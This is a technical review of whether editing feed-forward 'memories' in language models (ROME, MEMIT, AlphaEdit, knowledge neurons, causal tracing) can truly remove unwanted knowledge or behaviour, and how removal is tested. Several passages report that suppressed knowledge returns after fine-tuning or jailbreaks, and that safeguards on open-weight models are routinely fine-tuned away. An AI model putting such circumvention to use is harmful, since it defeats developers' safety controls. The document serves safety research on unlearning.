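# Can editing feed-forward memories reliably remove unwanted knowledge or behaviour from language models?

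## What it means to remove something from a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. It does this using billions of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training on an enormous collection of documents. Some of what the model learns is unwanted, such as a private address, an outdated fact, details useful to someone building a weapon, or a tendency to insult people.

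Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model has no equivalent of a database row that can be found and deleted. The dependable way to remove information is to take the documents containing it out of the training data and train a new model, but this is often too expensive for today's largest models. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to alter a finished model. One approach starts from the idea that the network's feed-forward layers act as memories that pair an input pattern with an output. If facts are stored there, a small change to the right weights might delete one fact and leave the others intact.

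### Inside a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a long stack of similar blocks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the standard account. Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. A block contains two components, and each adds its output to that stream without replacing what was there. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "Needle" can take in the fact that the word before it was "Space". The feed-forward layer, also known as a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at every position separately. Writing h for the stream as it enters a block, and leaving out some rescaling steps:

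h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector into a much wider one, the nonlinearity σ sets negative entries to zero (in the original design), and W₂ brings the result back to the width of the stream. After the last block, the model converts the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum of the layers' contributions, a researcher can examine what one layer contributed to an answer and change that contribution alone. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the model's weights, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers. Some newer models use more elaborate versions. Llama 3 has a gated feed-forward layer, and DeepSeek-V3 has a "mixture of experts", in which many feed-forward networks sit side by side and only a few run for any given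 token.

### A fact, a subject, a behaviour

The smallest thing anyone tries to remove is a single fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write a fact as a subject ("the Space Needle"), a relation ("is in the city of") and an object ("Seattle"). As a working definition, a model holds this fact if it continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Even with a single fact, it can be unclear which related facts should also be removed. In *Position*, a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Similarly, it is unclear whether a model that must forget that the Space Needle is in Seattle should also forget that it is in Washington State.

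A whole subject, such as the part of virology relevant to weapons, is harder to define. No list of triples covers it, because much of it consists of procedures and judgement, and it overlaps with ordinary medicine. Yoon and colleagues give the example of bomb-making, where the training data doesn't determine whether to block only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well, so the developer has to decide.

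Behaviours such as toxic replies have no object to delete. A toxic reply can follow almost any prompt, so a removal method has to generalise from its examples to new conversations. It also has to preserve some closely related knowledge, because a model that never insults anyone may still need to recognise an insult when a user asks for help with one.

### Editing and unlearning

Model editing means computing a small change to a model's weights so that chosen inputs give a new output. For example, Meng and colleagues edit a model so that it gives Paris as the location of the Space Needle. A deletion edit works the same way, but the new output is a refusal, a dummy word or anything else that does not contain the unwanted fact.

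Unlearning usually means further training, on two collections of examples: a forget set, whose content should go, and a retain set, whose content should stay. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test several recipes, of which the simplest to write down is gradient difference:

Loss = −Loss(forget) + α · Loss(retain)

Training lowers the total by raising the model's error on the forget set and keeping it low on the retain set. The number α sets how much weight the retain set gets.

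Two papers from 2026 argue that the word "unlearning" covers different goals. Unlearning is usually judged against a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues point out that this could be a model that never saw the particular examples in the forget set, or one that never saw any example of the concept behind them. They call the first goal "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the second. Suppose the forget set is one travel blog that mentions the Space Needle. Thousands of other pages say where the tower is, so perfect untraining would change almost nothing and the model would still answer "Seattle". Yoon and colleagues draw a similar distinction but use "machine unlearning" for something closer to the first goal, deleting the influence of a specified set of documents. They argue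 that blocking a topic or behaviour should be called something else, such as suppression, editing or refusal.

The dispute over terms matters because the definition used determines which evidence counts. A membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given document was in the training data, is a fair test of whether a privacy request has been met. Triantafillou and colleagues note that it is a poor test of whether dangerous knowledge has been removed, because a model can show no sign of having seen the listed documents and still have the knowledge in them. People who edit feed-forward memories are nearly always trying to remove the knowledge itself, whichever documents it came from.

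### Five tests of success

Studies in this field measure different things and call them all forgetting. Most of the measurements fall under one of five tests.

1. The answer is gone. After the edit, the original prompt no longer produces "Seattle". Meng and colleagues, who replace facts, count an edit as effective when the new object is more probable than the old one. For a deletion that is a low bar, because the old answer can stay in second place.

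2. The answer is gone under rephrasing. Researchers call this generalisation. "To visit the Space Needle, book a flight to" should fail as well, and so should a multiple-choice question. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) assumes an attacker who can only ask plain questions in various formats. That is a very weak attacker, and much like an ordinary user.

3. Other knowledge is intact. This is locality. The most telling checks use neighbours: other Seattle landmarks have to stay in Seattle. Meng and colleagues found that accuracy on randomly chosen facts hardly registers damage, since an edit is most likely to spill over onto related subjects.

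4. The answer cannot be read from internal states. A model may print a refusal while "Seattle" is still legible in the residual stream halfway up the stack. To find out, researchers train a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input) or translate those vectors into words. Finding the answer is good evidence that it survives. Failing to find it proves less, because a probe examines the activity that particular prompts set off, and the weights may hold information which those prompts do not bring up. Deeb and Roger mention one unlearning method that defeats probes and still gives way to jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a safeguard.

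5. The answer does not return after further training. Here someone fine-tunes the altered model, which means training it a little more on a small set of examples, and then asks again.

Recovery after further training is the hardest of these to interpret. If the new training examples contain the forgotten fact, its return may show only that the model has relearned it. Some researchers count the training steps needed to recover the fact, on the theory that a model recovers hidden knowledge faster than it learns new knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that nobody has a reliable baseline for judging what speed indicates hidden knowledge.

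### The held-out relearning test

Their own procedure avoids the problem by never fine-tuning the model on the facts used to test it. They randomly split a set of facts that the model knows well into two parts, T and V, and apply the unlearning method to both. Then they fine-tune the resulting model on T alone and test it on V.

If the method only trained the model to withhold answers of a certain kind, training on T reverses the withholding and also brings back the answers to V, because the same treatment suppressed both. Training on T can't restore V if the method erased it, because T doesn't contain the information in V.

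This test depends on T and V being independent. If T contained "The Space Needle is in the largest city in Washington State" and V contained "The Space Needle is in Seattle", a model that had truly lost the second fact could work it out from the first, and the experimenters would mistake the inference for a recovered memory. Deeb and Roger therefore chose facts that give no help with one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They divided each collection into five groups of 157 questions, four for T and one for V. One collection came from a well-known set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and before dividing it, they had to remove questions that drew on the same piece of information. They also invented a set of names with random birth years, which let them check independence directly. A model that had never seen any of the pairs was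 trained on T and scored at most 31.2 per cent on V, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

Two further details of the test guard against overstating how much a method removes. First, the unlearning uses plain text while the retraining and testing use multiple-choice questions, so a method does not score better by disrupting only one format. Second, the score is the recovery rate, which is accuracy on V after retraining the unlearned model divided by accuracy on V after retraining the original. A rate near one means that nearly all the knowledge came back. Even complete removal would not bring the rate to zero, because some guesses would be correct.

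The procedure is based on an exact definition of removal, which is that the weights after unlearning reveal nothing about the answer to a question. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should look the same, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. Formally, removal means I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

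If V comes back, the method hid it, but if V stays away, the method may have either removed it or hidden it well. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss information when a method hides each fact in a separate part of the network, because recovering T would then do little to recover V. This matters particularly for editing, because many editors compute a separate update for each fact, which is closer to that case than training on all the facts together. The test also needs information that can be split into independent parts. It is hard to find two parts of a skill such as writing code that do not help each other, and the same is largely true of toxic replies.

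### Suppression, removal and who needs which

Suppression stops a model from expressing content, while removal means that nobody can recover the content from the weights. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) add a level between the two, in which the model's internal traces of the content weaken but don't vanish. A method can pass the first three tests by suppression alone. The tests that examine internal states and train the model further are meant to detect this.

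Cooper and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, to mean taking documents out of the training data, and they stress that this guarantees little about the model's output. A model can still generate a phone number that was not in its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Cooper and colleagues class model editing as a method of suppression, and Yoon and colleagues likewise describe it as overwriting behaviour. These are judgements about the aim of editing, and experiments are needed to show whether a given edit leaves the old fact recoverable.

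How much the difference between suppression and removal matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that serves a model behind an interface can filter its outputs, patch the model when someone finds a hole, or withdraw it. Users never touch the weights, so suppression may be all the company needs, provided it survives rephrasing and determined attempts to get around it. Yoon and colleagues accept that not answering is often enough when the purpose is to control outputs. But *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, warns that a filter may leave the information intact, and that nobody should present filtering as removal from the model without evidence from attempts to recover the information. A company that lets customers fine-tune the model also gives up part of its protection.

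A developer who publishes the weights has none of these controls. Anyone can download the file, inspect the model's internal states and train it further without the developer seeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from such open-weight models than from closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned versions of thousands of open-weight models to switch off their safeguards. For this developer, suppression only delays the return of the unwanted knowledge or behaviour, possibly for a short time.

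Removal is more useful to the publisher, but it does not stop a model from learning the target again. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs cases in which a model holds no information about the target and a single step of fine-tuning supplies it. In the held-out relearning test the attacker never sees V, but a real attacker may own a virology textbook, and no deletion prevents a model from learning what is in it. Removal helps the publisher because the attacker then has to supply this material.

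## The case for reading feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The argument that feed-forward layers store facts starts by rewriting the layer's formula. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, leave out the bias terms and write

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

where x is the vector entering the layer and f is the nonlinearity. K and V are the matrices W₁ and W₂ of the earlier formula, laid out so that each has one row for every hidden unit, or neuron. Multiplied out, this is a sum over the neurons:

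FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ)vₘ

The row kᵢ is neuron i's key. Its dot product with the input x is a score for how well the two match. After f sets negative scores to zero, the layer adds the neuron's value, vᵢ, to its output in proportion to the score. If some neuron's key matched mentions of the Space Needle and its value raised the probability of "Seattle", that neuron would be a memory of where the tower stands, and setting its value to zero would delete that memory.

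An older design, the neural memory, computes softmax(xKᵀ)V. Softmax converts the match scores into positive shares that add up to one, so a better match for one key shrinks the shares of all the others. The feed-forward layer doesn't normalise its scores this way, so each neuron's coefficient for a given input depends only on its own key. Many neurons can be active at once, and deleting one key-value pair doesn't change the contributions of the others in that layer.

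Any feed-forward layer can be written as a key-value memory, even if its weights are random. Only experiments can show whether a trained layer's keys match recognisable patterns and whether its values make the right answers more likely.

### Gated layers

Recent models complicate the picture. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that they have largely converged on a gated layer with three matrices. In the common SwiGLU version, found in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), neuron i's coefficient is

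cᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

gᵢ is a row of the "gate" matrix and uᵢ a row of the "up" matrix, while a third, "down" matrix supplies the value. Each neuron now has two match scores, which the layer multiplies. *MemoryLLM* (2026) treats uᵢ as the key and the gate as a learned reweighting. But in *STEM* (2026), replacing the up matrix with a lookup table for individual tokens improved performance, while replacing the gate in the same way harmed it. This suggests that much of the sensitivity to context lies in the gate, so neither row alone describes when a neuron is active. The score from uᵢ can also be negative, and the layer then usually subtracts the value.

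*EVA* (2026), a paper on editing models to resist jailbreaks, avoids the choice by defining the key as the whole list of coefficients (c₁, …, cₘ), which the down matrix converts into an output. This definition works equally well for the older layers.

### One neuron or the whole matrix

These two definitions of a key belong to different claims about memory. In Geva and colleagues' neuron-level version, a key is a fixed row of weights and each neuron is one memory. Meng and colleagues propose a matrix-level version, which they explicitly distinguish from the first. For them, a key is a pattern of activity across all the hidden neurons, and the entire output matrix W is a linear associative memory, an idea that dates from 1972.

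Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, define such a memory as a weighted sum of products of vectors. In the simplest case, with k now standing for a pattern of activity,

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

If every key has length one, then looking up the key kⱼ returns

Wkⱼ = vⱼ + the sum over all other pairs of (kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ

The added sum is interference, which vanishes if the keys are at right angles to one another. Wang and Sato assume that they nearly are, but in practice keys can overlap. If the keys for the Space Needle and Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, have a dot product of 0.3, looking up either one also returns 30 per cent of the other's value. Meng and colleagues allow for overlap by treating W as the matrix that fits all the key-value pairs with the smallest total squared error.

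In the matrix-level version, a fact can involve thousands of neurons, each of which can take part in thousands of facts. Editing algorithms such as ROME rely on this version, so evidence against one-neuron memories isn't necessarily evidence against these algorithms.

### What activates a key and what its value predicts

Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer, and picked ten neurons at random from each layer. For each neuron's key, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that matched it best. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for all 160 keys. In the lower layers most patterns were superficial, such as a key in the first layer that matched text ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards more of them concerned meaning,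 such as a key in layer 16 that matched passages about television programmes.

The evidence on values is weaker. The researchers turned each value into a ranking of possible next words, using the same matrix that converts the model's final vector into probabilities. They checked whether the top word was the one that followed the key's best-matching example. In the first ten layers it almost never was. In higher layers, agreement reached 3.5 per cent, which is thousands of times the rate expected by chance but still a small minority of neurons. This is a strict test, since a value's top word may be sensible even if it doesn't come next in that one example.

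Single neurons also did not usually determine a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual neuron. The study gives good evidence that neurons detect patterns, but a pattern such as "ends in 'substitutes'" is very different from a fact about the world.

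### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts directly. They worked with BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and gave each neuron a score for its contribution to a correct answer:

Attribution = w̄ × ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

Here w is the neuron's activity, w̄ is its normal level, and P is the probability of the correct answer. In effect, the method raises the neuron's activity from zero to normal in small steps and adds up the effect on P. For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly across many differently worded prompts and called them knowledge neurons.

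The researchers found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact. Two facts about different relations, such as a birthplace and an occupation, shared almost no knowledge neurons. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31 per cent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. In an early attempt at deletion, the researchers zeroed the values of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for birthplace facts. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, roughly doubled on birthplace prompts and rose by 1 per cent on others.

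The neurons clearly affect the model's recall of facts. The small number of neurons per fact is less impressive than it looks, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average fell between two and five. A 29 per cent drop also leaves most of the answer's probability in place.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a method that runs the model three times, to find the layers and token positions that matter to an answer.

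1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the experimenters record its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the words "The Space Needle" at the input. The model now usually fails to answer "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one of the recorded vectors, at one layer and one token position.

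The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large effect means that much of the information needed for the answer passes through that point.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored only the output of feed-forward layers at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also restored vectors in the lowest layers while holding the later feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. The benefit disappeared, which did not happen when they held the attention outputs instead.

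Causal tracing experiments led researchers to conclude that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. But because causal tracing changes only the model's activations, it shows that the answer depends on what these layers compute without showing that their weights contain the fact or that they are the best layers to edit.

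### Enrichment and extraction

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) adds detail to this account by describing recall in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J as a three-step process.

The first is enrichment, in which the early and middle layers build a vector at the subject's last token that encodes many things about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top-ranked words for GPT-2's vector included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". On average, the share of a vector's top 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose through the layers to nearly half. Cancelling the output of early feed-forward layers cut this share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.

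In the second step, information about the relation, such as "is owned by", moves to the final position. In the third step, attention at the final position extracts the wanted attribute from the subject's vector. In 68.2 per cent of GPT-2's queries, the model's answer was the top word in what some attention layer added to the final position, compared with 31.3 per cent for feed-forward layers. Attention does more than copy, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's own vector.

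Enrichment is the best support for reading feed-forward layers as memories in models of this type, because it ties those layers to information about particular subjects. Extraction complicates this reading because in 30.2 per cent of GPT-2's extractions, and 39.3 per cent of GPT-J's, an attention component's own weights linked the subject to the answer. Deleting the association from a feed-forward layer would leave that link in place.

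### Neurons that serve several concepts

The students who labelled keys for the 2020 study found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. One key in layer 5 matched text ending in the word "press", including instructions to press a button, and also text about the news media. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Zeroing its value to delete one concept also disturbs the others.

A popular response is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

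x̂ = ReLU(xW_enc + b_enc)W_dec + b_dec

Training keeps x̂ close to x while penalising the use of many features at once, in the hope that each feature will stand for one concept. The formula has the same shape as a feed-forward layer, so Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the layer's neurons are just as interpretable. In one test, a language model describes a neuron or feature and then uses the description to predict when it will be active. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, neurons scored 0.751 and autoencoder features 0.817. A version of the model with random weights scored 0.656.

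The result weakens the case for preferring autoencoder features, but it only modestly supports the idea that individual neurons act as memories. One of the researchers inspected 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from another model, without knowing which was which, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features.

Many facts also lack a fixed set of neurons. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) identified the knowledge neurons for several rephrasings of each fact and compared the sets. In LLaMA3-8B, 77 per cent of facts had little overlap between sets under all three search methods, and a second threshold for overlap gave 70 per cent. Chen and colleagues infer that the neurons depend more on the query than on the fact, and that attention helps to select them. Earlier work described in *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) found that some facts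 have several sets of neurons, any one of which can express the fact by itself.

The matrix-level version is consistent with most of this, since it predicts that facts are spread across neurons. It still needs an explanation for how one key can match many phrasings. Causal tracing suggests this is possible because the lookup happens at the subject's last token, and the subject often stays the same when the rest of the sentence changes.

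### Storage outside the feed-forward layers

The algebra of associative memory is not specific to feed-forward layers, and Wang and Sato also apply it to attention matrices. Attention layers seem to store more in some models than in others. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models mostly fitted the earlier account, but in Qwen models, and DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention layers also had large effects.

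Their other tests gave mixed results. In one Qwen model, severing the most important attention layer reduced the restoration effect by only 8 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the corresponding feed-forward layer. Choe and colleagues argue that information can flow around a severed attention layer, and when they blocked five layers in a row, attention mattered again. On this evidence, feed-forward layers matter in every model family, but an editor can't assume that they hold everything.

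Small artificial models show that quite different arrangements are possible. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a feed-forward layer built to hold a chosen set of facts and placed in a one-layer transformer. Under suitable conditions, swapping in a layer that held other facts changed the model's answers to match. Those conditions included removing residual connections, which ordinary transformers have.

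In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) obtained the opposite result. They trained a one-layer model on random facts, froze its feed-forward layer, and changed the vectors that represent the subjects so that they encoded new facts. The frozen layer handled the new facts without retraining. In this model, the subject vectors held the facts, and the feed-forward layer only selected the requested attribute. Changing such a layer to delete one person's birthplace could damage the model's recall of birthplaces in general. Ravfogel and colleagues have run only preliminary tests on full-size models, where they think a similar structure might form in the intermediate layers.

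### Facts or word patterns

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) doubt that feed-forward layers store knowledge. Applying Dai and colleagues' method to grammar, they traced BERT's choice between words such as "this" and "these" to two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word tends to accompany plurals but doesn't require them, so the neuron seemed to reflect which words occur together. Suppressing these neurons reversed BERT's choice in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. They also found that causal tracing shows a neat division between feed-forward layers and attention on average, but not for many individual facts. In their view, feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns".

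This disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge, which may not matter to someone who wants to remove a home address from a model. The low reversal rate is also evidence mainly against the neuron-level version, since ROME changed the answer to the edited prompt in at least 96 per cent of cases in the same study. But if memories are tied to particular wording, a deletion is likely to fail when the prompt is rephrased.

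### What removal needs

Even if feed-forward layers store the Space Needle's location, removing that fact requires a change that destroys every usable copy of it and leaves the rest intact. This is possible only if the fact can be separated from whatever else is stored.

Chen and colleagues had this problem when they erased facts that lacked a stable set of neurons. In LLaMA3-8B, zeroing the neurons for one prompt gave a generalisation score of only 0.04 out of 1. Zeroing the neurons for all the prompts raised that score to 0.40, but cut the locality score from 0.90 to 0.50 and more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

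Ye and colleagues used a benchmark to test whether one attribute of a subject, such as Japan's capital, can be changed without changing others, such as its continent. When they intervened on neurons in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the other attributes stayed the same about 95 per cent of the time, but the intended one changed in only about 1 per cent of attempts. Intervening on autoencoder features changed it no more often.

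Working with the whole matrix avoids the search for the right neurons but makes it difficult to delete a single fact about a subject. A GPT-style model processes each token without using later ones, so in "The Space Needle is in the city of", the key at the end of "Space Needle" can't depend on which property the sentence is about. The same key has to serve for the tower's location, height and architect, so deleting the location means removing only part of what that key returns.

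Engineers can build feed-forward layers that store facts separately. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes layers constructed from modules that allow facts to be edited individually. So far the analysis covers only constructed layers in one-layer transformers. Ordinary language models learn their weights by predicting text, which doesn't require facts to be easy to remove one at a time.

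## How an edit rewrites a memory and becomes a deletion

The best-known editing algorithms take one input to a feed-forward layer, set a target output for it, and compute the least disruptive change to the output matrix W that produces that target. This doesn't require finding every weight that helps a model recall a fact, such as where the Space Needle is. Meng and colleagues built the first algorithm described here, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to replace facts. Researchers have since used ROME and its successors for deletion, mostly by changing the target output.

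### ROME step by step

ROME edits a single layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18, near where feed-forward outputs had their largest average effect in causal tracing. They used it for every fact and conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

The next step is to find the key, k∗. The activity of the hidden neurons at the last token of "Space Needle" varies with the words before it, so ROME runs the model on 20 short random texts that end with the subject and takes the average:

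k∗ = (1/N) × the sum over prefixes xⱼ of k(xⱼ + "Space Needle")

The third step is to find a value, v∗, that makes the model give the new answer. ROME replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z and adjusts z by gradient descent, leaving the weights alone. For a move to Paris, it minimises

−log P("Paris" | xⱼ + "The Space Needle is in the city of"), averaged over the prefixes, plus a penalty

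The penalty measures how much z changes the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a". It is meant to stop the edited model from describing the tower as something else, but an edit can still cause this kind of error. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

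The key is the same for any question about the tower, so the relation affects the edit only through v∗. The layer will therefore output roughly v∗ even for a question about the tower's height.

The last step inserts the pair. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already uses and the columns of V their values. ROME solves

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k∗ = v∗

It assumes that the old matrix W is the best fit to the old pairs, so that WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. C is called the second moment of the keys, and it records which directions ordinary keys point in and how strongly. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

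(W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

The constraint then determines Λ. If r = v∗ − Wk∗ is the gap between the output the editor wants and the one the layer gives now,

W′ = W + r(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

V no longer appears in the equation, so the editor doesn't need a list of what the layer stores. An estimate of C is enough, and Meng and colleagues computed theirs from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

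*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives the same formula from a different goal, which is to keep the layer's outputs for a large sample of keys as close as possible to what they were while forcing the new output for k∗. This derivation doesn't assume that training fitted W to a set of facts. The success of a ROME edit is therefore weak evidence that the layer stored the old fact, since the formula would be the least disruptive way to change one output of any matrix.

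### What the edit does to other keys

ROME's update is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix. It can move the layer's outputs only along the direction of r. Multiplying the update by another key, k, shows how far that key's output moves:

W′k − Wk = r × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The fraction is one for k∗ and zero for a key that doesn't overlap with it under the weighting C⁻¹. This weighting counts overlap less in common directions than in rare ones, so the edit has less effect on keys that appear often in the Wikipedia sample.

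A layer with two hidden neurons is enough to show the effect. Suppose W is the identity matrix, so each key comes out unchanged, and the sample contains the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once. Then C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit should make the key k∗ = (1, 1) give v∗ = (1, −1).

The gap is r = (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (0, −2). C⁻¹k∗ is (0.25, 1), and k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ is 1.25. The update adds (−0.4, −1.6) to the second row of W and leaves the first unchanged, so W′ has rows (1, 0) and (−0.4, −0.6). The edited key now gives (1, −1), as intended. The second coordinate of the output also shifts by −0.4 for the common key (1, 0) and by −1.6 for the rare key (0, 1), although the edit was meant to leave both outputs unchanged.

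An update that ignored C would have shifted both by −1. The squared shifts over the five sampled keys add up to 5 for that update and 3.2 for ROME's, the lowest possible total. ROME does this by putting most of the disturbance on the rare key. An edit can therefore look harmless on average while changing a lot about subjects that rarely appear in the sample.

### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

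ROME inserts one fact at a time, which is impractical for someone who has to delete thousands of addresses. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J).

For each fact i, MEMIT first looks for a vector zᵢ that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at the subject's last token, at the top layer L of the range. The algorithm then works upwards from the lowest layer. At layer l it tries to add

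rᵢ = (zᵢ − hᵢ) / (L − l + 1)

where hᵢ is the current residual stream at layer L. In GPT-J, layer 3 gets a sixth of the gap. MEMIT then runs the model again, gives layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and continues until layer 8 gets everything that is left.

Within each layer, MEMIT stacks the keys of all the edited facts as the columns of K₁ and the vectors rᵢ as the columns of R. It minimises the squared error on old and new pairs together, which gives the update

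Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where C₀ = λ × the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text

The number λ sets how much the old associations count against the new ones, and a typical value is 15,000.

ROME fits the new output exactly, while MEMIT balances fitting it against preserving the old outputs. For a single fact and a single layer, MEMIT's update equals ROME's multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k∗. In the two-neuron example, with C₀ = C, s is 1.25 and MEMIT makes about 56 per cent of the requested change. A larger λ makes s smaller, so MEMIT preserves the outputs for other keys better but makes less of the requested change.

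A batch editor can also avoid this compromise. Gupta and colleagues derived a version of ROME for batches, called EMMET:

Δ = R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹

In practice, a small added term keeps the inversion stable. The formula requires the edited keys to be independent. This is a problem for two facts about the same subject, because they share a key and no matrix can return two different outputs for one key.

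### AlphaEdit: protecting chosen keys

Making many ROME or MEMIT edits in sequence damages other facts and eventually the whole model, as Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. AlphaEdit is meant to prevent this by restricting edits to directions that the protected knowledge doesn't use.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start with the keys K₀ of about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. They break K₀K₀ᵀ into separate directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the sampled keys use it. Directions with an eigenvalue below 0.01 count as free. If the columns of Û are the free directions, the projection matrix is

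P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a key by P keeps only the part that lies in free directions, so PK₀ is close to zero. An update of the form ΔP therefore leaves the outputs for the sampled keys almost unchanged:

(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

The full AlphaEdit update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, which the method is also designed to preserve. The identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large updates.

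In the two-neuron example both directions are in use, so AlphaEdit's cut-off would leave no direction free to edit. Suppose the editor instead protects the first direction and allows changes along the second. If the edit must still succeed exactly, the second row of W′ becomes (0, −1). The output for the common key (1, 0) no longer changes, but the output for the rare key (0, 1) changes by −2, more than under ROME. With AlphaEdit's penalty, the output for the rare key changes by only −1, but the edit achieves only half of its intended change.

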